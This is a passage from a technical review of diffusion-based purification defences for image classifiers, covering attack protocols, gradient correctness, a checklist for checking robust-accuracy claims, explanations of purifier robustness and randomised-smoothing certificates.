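The dispute over protocols is partly about how many attempts the attacker gets, since each attempt faces a new random draw of the purification. For an attacker with one attempt, the right score is the average accuracy over fresh purifications of the finished adversarial image. For an attacker who gets ten attempts before the system blocks the account, the right score is the share of images that are classified correctly all ten times.

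Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier submissions, so an attacker can retry without limit. Given enough retries, any defence that relies on a single purification and has a real chance of error will eventually fail, even on a clean image. Such a defence is better judged by its average performance over its random noise. A vote over many purifications estimates this from the predicted labels, while Du and colleagues estimate it by averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications.

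Taking a majority vote over several purifications doesn't stop an attacker from resubmitting an image until it is misclassified. If each purification leads to the correct label 90% of the time, a vote of eleven is wrong about 0.03% of the time, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one error is about 26%. A larger vote makes this chance much smaller but takes more computation. If the attacker pushes the rate of correct labels below 50%, however, each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely.

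Defenders can reasonably object that few real systems match a test that counts an image as a failure if any of 1,000 draws fails. A low-frequency attack is also weak evidence about robustness under a norm. Computing exact gradients takes many minutes per image, although Kassis and colleagues reply that an attacker can prepare the images in advance. But at the same budget, with each finished image purified only once, attacks using exact gradients still leave DiffPure's robustness more than 20 points below the 70.64% originally reported.

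The more useful response has been to build purifiers with few enough steps to compute their full gradients, such as ADBM and NADD. Wesego and Rooshenas also found that a version of TARO largely withstood the low-frequency attack. Kassis and colleagues suggest purifiers with private random behaviour that attackers can't reproduce, but warn that this design could easily merely hide its gradients.

### Checking a claimed robust accuracy

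1. **Perturbations.** Look for the norm and the budget. If the limit is a perceptual distance, ask where the threshold came from and whether people tested it on images of that size.
2. **Gradients.** Exact gradients through the whole defence are best, and a surrogate is a fair substitute. A figure that rests on BPDA or the adjoint method alone says little about a purifier.
3. **Proof that the gradients are right.** Testers can compare them with ordinary backpropagation on a version short enough to fit in memory. Du and colleagues' gradients matched to within about one part in a million. If the defence uses guidance or an inner optimisation loop, the attack must include second-order terms.
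4. **Attacks without gradients.** These should do worse than the gradient-based attack, but that alone proves little. Kang, Song and Li found that Square Attack left DiffPure at 82.81%, so the original 70.64% would have passed this check.
5. **Effort.** Accuracy should have stopped falling as the testers added attack steps and random draws.
6. **Fresh noise.** The tester should score the finished image on new draws, not on the draw that ended the attack.
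7. **Scoring rule.** One purification, survival of N tries and a majority vote are different measures. The clean accuracy should use the same rule as the robust accuracy.
8. **Sample.** Work out the margin of error. With 64 images it is about 12 points near 50% accuracy.
9. **Independence.** A figure is much safer if a group that did not design the defence has attacked it and reached a similar result.

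## Where the robustness comes from and how much can be proved

Under attacks with exact gradients at 8/255, DiffPure still classifies between 42% and 48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while an undefended classifier scores about zero. Researchers disagree about why purification helps. The reason affects whether a better attack, a leaked random seed or a different kind of perturbation would remove the remaining robustness.

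The usual explanation goes like this:

1. An attacked image lies outside the set of natural images.
2. The added noise hides the perturbation.
3. The reverse process then produces only natural images that are close to the input.
4. A natural image close to the input usually has the right label, and the classifier recognises it.

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives step 3 a precise form. As Kassis and colleagues quote it, the probability that purification turns an input x into an image x̂ is proportional to

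p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1−α)) ),

where p is the density of natural images and α is the value of α(t\*) in the noise schedule. The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to the input. If the formula held exactly, attacks would be hard. Of two equally natural images, the one closer to the input is the more likely output. An attacker would therefore have to move the input closer to an image of another class than to the original, which is possible only if the two images are less than twice the perturbation's length apart. Such pairs are probably rare at the usual budgets. But the formula assumes a network that estimates the score perfectly.

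### Randomness

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, argue that most of the robustness comes from the attacker not knowing the defence's random draws. They ran DiffPure's procedure with a smaller DDPM network and attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using 20 PGD steps with 10 draws per step. They then repeated the attack after giving the attacker the exact noise the defence would use in the test.

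| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Forward process only | 45.41 |
| Reverse process only | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

With DDIM, which adds no noise in the reverse process, an attacker who knew the forward noise could remove almost all the robustness. Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness mainly keeps attackers from finding the most effective attack direction, and that the diffusion model itself is poor at removing perturbations.

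The experiment supports the first conclusion better than it supports calling the remaining robustness an illusion. Let r(x + δ, ξ) be 1 if the defence classifies x + δ correctly with noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

min over δ of E_ξ[ r(x + δ, ξ) ] ≥ E_ξ[ min over δ of r(x + δ, ξ) ].

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker chooses the perturbation before the defence draws its noise, and on the right side, afterwards. The inequality holds for every randomised defence, so knowing the noise never hurts the attacker. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers, each of which can be fooled, but not by the same perturbation. An attacker who sees the result of the toss always succeeds, but would succeed only half the time without seeing it, even with exact gradients.

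The 16.80% figure therefore applies if the random seed leaks or the attacker can predict it. The 47.27% figure applies if the noise is fresh and the attacker has only one attempt, but it is only an upper bound. The attack lowered it to 41.02% with 200 steps and 20 draws.

Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker 128 possible noise draws and averaged the gradients over all of them. A single step along the averaged gradient raised the loss much less than a step designed for one known draw. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for every draw. However, one step is a weak attack. The low-frequency attack in DiffBreak found changes that work for most draws, although it was not limited to 8/255.

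If the denoiser removes adversarial perturbations poorly, training it on them should help. Liu and colleagues' Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) fine-tunes the diffusion model this way. Before adding a perturbation to an image, ADDT replaces each of its values with a Gaussian value of the same rank, so that the perturbation looks more like the Gaussian noise the model was trained on. ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy from 55.96% to 62.11%, and the DDPM version's from 47.27% to 51.46%, or from 20.41% to 23.73% on CIFAR-100. It also improved accuracy when the attacker knew all the noise used in purification, so at least part of the gain comes from better purification.

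These figures also explain the 14-point gap that Kassis and colleagues blamed on faulty gradients in this group's attack. The 62.11% they cite for DiffPure is the score with ADDT. Plain DiffPure scored 55.96%, or 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws, almost the same as the 48.05% Kassis and colleagues found.

Liu and colleagues also suggest adding more randomness to make the attacker's gradients vary more. This is less promising than improving the purification, because an attacker could remove some of the gain by averaging over more draws.

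### Compression

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean images was 1.08 before purification, and rose to 3.64 with DDPM and 2.81 with DDIM. Structural similarity to the clean image also fell, from 0.965 to 0.796 with DDPM.

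This rules out the simplest version of the usual explanation, but not the version set out above, which only requires the output to be some natural image with the right label. Liu and Wei tested that version with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a neural network. Purification made the attacked images look more natural, in that it brought them closer to the clean set, but across samplers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robustness.

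Most of the distance to the clean image comes from the purifier's randomness. Liu and Wei purified slightly perturbed copies of one image, which were about 1.00 from their centre. When each purification drew new noise, the outputs were 3.28 from their centre. When every purification used the same noise, the outputs were only 0.24 from their centre, so for any given noise the purifier shrinks differences between inputs to about a quarter of their size.

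They measure this shrinking with a compression rate,

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier with its noise held fixed and η is a random perturbation of the same size as the attack. A lower rate means stronger compression. The table compares it with accuracy under PGD when the attacker knows the noise. "Reverse only" runs the reverse process without adding noise to the image first.

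| Sampler and steps | Compression rate | Accuracy, noise known (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 10 | 0.552 | 0.1 |
| DDPM, 50 | 0.299 | 8.6 |
| DDIM, 100 | 0.281 | 10.9 |
| DDPM, 100 | 0.231 | 23.7 |
| DDPM, 150 | 0.201 | 35.3 |
| Reverse only, 100 | 0.195 | 34.9 |

Accuracy rises steeply as the compression rate approaches 0.2, and the three samplers lie on roughly the same curve. Accuracy rises because the perturbation is weaker when it reaches the classifier. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of eight intensity levels shrinks to about 1.8 levels, and the classifier still labels some images correctly at that strength. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on each image, and predicted the purifier's robustness from these sizes and the compression rate. For 100 steps they predicted 26.0% for DDPM, 10.6% for DDIM and 40.9% for the reverse-only version. The last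 prediction is six points too high, probably because the rate is an average over random directions, whereas an attacker chooses directions in which perturbations shrink less.

The reverse-only result fits poorly with step 2 of the usual explanation. The reverse-only version adds no initial noise to hide the perturbation, yet at 100 steps it compresses more than either of the other versions and is more robust when the attacker knows the noise.

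Liu and Wei use a Gaussian model to explain the compression. In this model, perturbations shrink most along directions in which natural images vary little, as in the two-coordinate example of purification by gradient steps.

Liu and Wei attribute most of the reported robustness to gradient masking, in which randomness hides useful gradients from the attacker. In their tests, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. That comparison overstates the effect of knowing the noise, because the 71.9% was measured against PGD with one noise draw per step, and averaging over draws had already lowered accuracy to 59.3%.

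They also found that the perturbation from averaged gradients had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one designed for the noise used in the test. They explain why this matters with a geometric model, in which a perturbation fools the classifier when its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold. The less an attack points in that direction, the more robust the defence appears. Their attacks fit this pattern, although none had a correlation between 0.2 and 1. But an attacker who can't know the noise in advance should aim for the best average result, so a low correlation doesn't prove that such an attacker could have done better.

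When the attacker knew the noise, the two groups measured robust accuracies of 16.80% and 23.7% for similar DDPM purifiers, so roughly 20 points of DiffPure's robustness do not depend on keeping the noise secret. Neither group tested likelihood maximisation, RDC or CausalDiff this way.

### Suppressing and redirecting perturbations

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, looked at what purifiers do to individual pixel values. They purified each image ten times and averaged the results. They then made five copies of the image, in each of which they randomly raised or lowered every value by 16/255, and purified and averaged these in the same way. Each value in the output fell into one of three groups:

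- **Purified:** it never moved by more than 2/255.
- **Smooth:** it moved further each time and always in the same direction, although the input had been raised in some copies and lowered in others.
- **Sensitive:** anything else, which leaves an attacker something to use.

Many values were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect a perturbation and rarely reverse it. This agrees with the compression results, since a purifier can reduce a perturbation's effect without restoring the original image.

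The evidence is weaker than for compression. It comes from inspecting maps of ImageNet-type photographs with random noise, not attacked CIFAR-10 images. For a random purifier, the "smooth" group can also arise by chance, because all five comparisons use the same average of ten purifications as their baseline. If the purifier ignored the perturbation and varied only by chance, that baseline would be the lowest or highest of the six averages one time in three, and all five copies would then appear to move the same way. The 2/255 threshold removes some of these cases but probably not all. Repeating the test with unperturbed copies would show how many remain.

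### DiffBreak's theorem

The usual explanation treats the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker must get past. Kassis and colleagues prove that a gradient attack acts on the diffusion model itself. Their attacker uses gradient steps with EOT to lower M_y, the classifier's probability for the true label y after purification. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker wants to lower the expected value of M_y over the purifier's random outputs.
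2. That expectation can be written as an average over whole reverse paths, from the noisy image to the purified one.
3. If the functions involved are smooth enough, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients.
4. Each of those gradients passes through the score network at every step, so changing x changes the paths and the distribution of purified images.

The theorem describes the result as if the attacker had chosen new weights for the score network. The attack changes the network's outputs by changing its inputs, while the weights stay fixed. The proof requires the purifier and classifier to be differentiable, and in practice the attack also needs accurate gradients and enough random draws to estimate the average.

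This removes the premise, in step 3 of the usual explanation, that the reverse process keeps matching the distribution of natural images for any input. DensePure's formula depends on accurate scores, and an attacker can search for inputs where the scores are wrong.

The theorem shows that the premise can't be assumed, but not that purifiers fail. By the chain rule, much the same result holds for any differentiable step in front of a classifier, including one that works well. The theorem also doesn't establish how large a perturbation the attacker needs, or that one exists within the budget. The evidence that purifiers fail comes from the attack results.

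### What randomised smoothing proves

A defender can prove robustness without assuming anything about the diffusion model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f chooses most often. If f chooses this class with probability at least p > ½, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

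R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the one-sided form, which assumes the worst case, that all the remaining probability belongs to a single rival class.

The proof finds the classifier that a perturbation would harm most. That classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary and assigns one side to the right class. Moving the input a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the right class from p to

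Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

which stays above ½ as long as r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier loses at most this much.

For example, with σ = 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. This covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, so a radius of 0.58 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.7/255.

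Reaching a radius of 1.74 at σ = 0.25 would require a classifier that errs on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion, which no realistic number of samples could confirm. If all of 100,000 copies are classified correctly, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.95. With more noise, at σ = 1, p = 0.96 would be enough, but the standard deviation of the noise would then equal the whole range from black to white.

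DiffPure also adds Gaussian noise, but it normally predicts from one random draw, whereas smoothing takes a vote over many. Liu and colleagues point out that this changes the attacker's task. With one fixed draw, a small change to the image can raise the loss sharply even if the average over many draws changes slowly. The certificate for the averaged classifier does not cover a single purification.

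The guarantee also requires the rest of the defence to use only the noisy image. GDMP and NADD use the original input again during the reverse process, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It also doesn't apply to ScoreOpt or CausalDiff as published. For it to apply, the defender would have to add noise first and take a vote over the entire procedure.

### Certificates from diffusion models

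An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, which makes p low and the radius small. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts an existing diffusion model in front of it. The method, a form of denoised smoothing, works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the noise level t at which the diffusion model expects the same ratio of noise to image, and rescale the noisy image to match.
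3. Denoise it in a single pass and classify the result.
4. Repeat with new noise, count the votes and compute the radius.

On the usual schedule, σ = 0.25 corresponds to about step 145 of 1,000, which is somewhat more noise than DiffPure adds. The certificate's proof holds for any function f, including a denoiser that makes mistakes on unusual inputs, so DiffBreak's theorem doesn't weaken the certificate.

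Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, while an attack gives an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on denoised images and certified about 79% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 66% at 0.5 and 36% at 1.0.

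DensePure replaces the single denoising pass with the full reverse process. It runs this process several times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote over the results. On ImageNet, DensePure improved on earlier methods by about seven points on average, but it takes much more computation, since a certificate already needs thousands of noisy copies per image.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) doesn't use a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues, who also built RDC, changed the diffusion classifier so that it estimates how probable a noisy image is under each class, then applied randomised smoothing. They certified over 80% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, without extra training data. CausalDiff's reported accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 is about 16 points higher, at 86.33%, but unlike the certified figure, it could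 fall under a better attack.

Other certificates cover the full ℓ∞ budget directly. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) trains networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change, and uses a diffusion model only to generate extra training images. These networks reach a certified accuracy of a little over 40% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is close to DiffPure's accuracy under the strongest attacks at that budget, but the certified accuracy is guaranteed. The networks also need no random draws at prediction time and classify an image in one pass, but their clean accuracy is much lower.

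### Which unseen attacks a certificate covers

A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation with ℓ2 length below R, whatever algorithm finds it. It therefore holds against attacks not yet invented, attackers with perfect gradients, and any mixture of attacks whose combined perturbation stays below R in ℓ2. It also covers perturbations measured in another norm if their ℓ2 length is below R. For example, it covers every perturbation with ℓ1 length below R, because ℓ2 length never exceeds ℓ1 length.

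Spatial attacks such as StAdv may fall outside the radius even when they are hard to see. If a CIFAR-10 image has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values (32 rows, three colours) from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance is √96 ≈ 9.8, or 17 times the radius in the example above. A shift of a tenth of a pixel, with the values blended accordingly, gives 0.98, which is still outside the radius. With a fifth of the contrast, the same shift gives 0.20, which the certificate covers. Whether the certificate protects against StAdv therefore depends on the image and the size of the shift.

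The same limit applies to broad, smooth changes. Brightening every value by five levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.1, although it hardly alters the picture. Fog and the low-frequency attack can easily exceed that distance. Kassis and colleagues make this objection to certificates in general, and also object to the number of samples that certificates need. An image outside the radius may still be classified correctly, but the defender has to rely on tests for those attacks.
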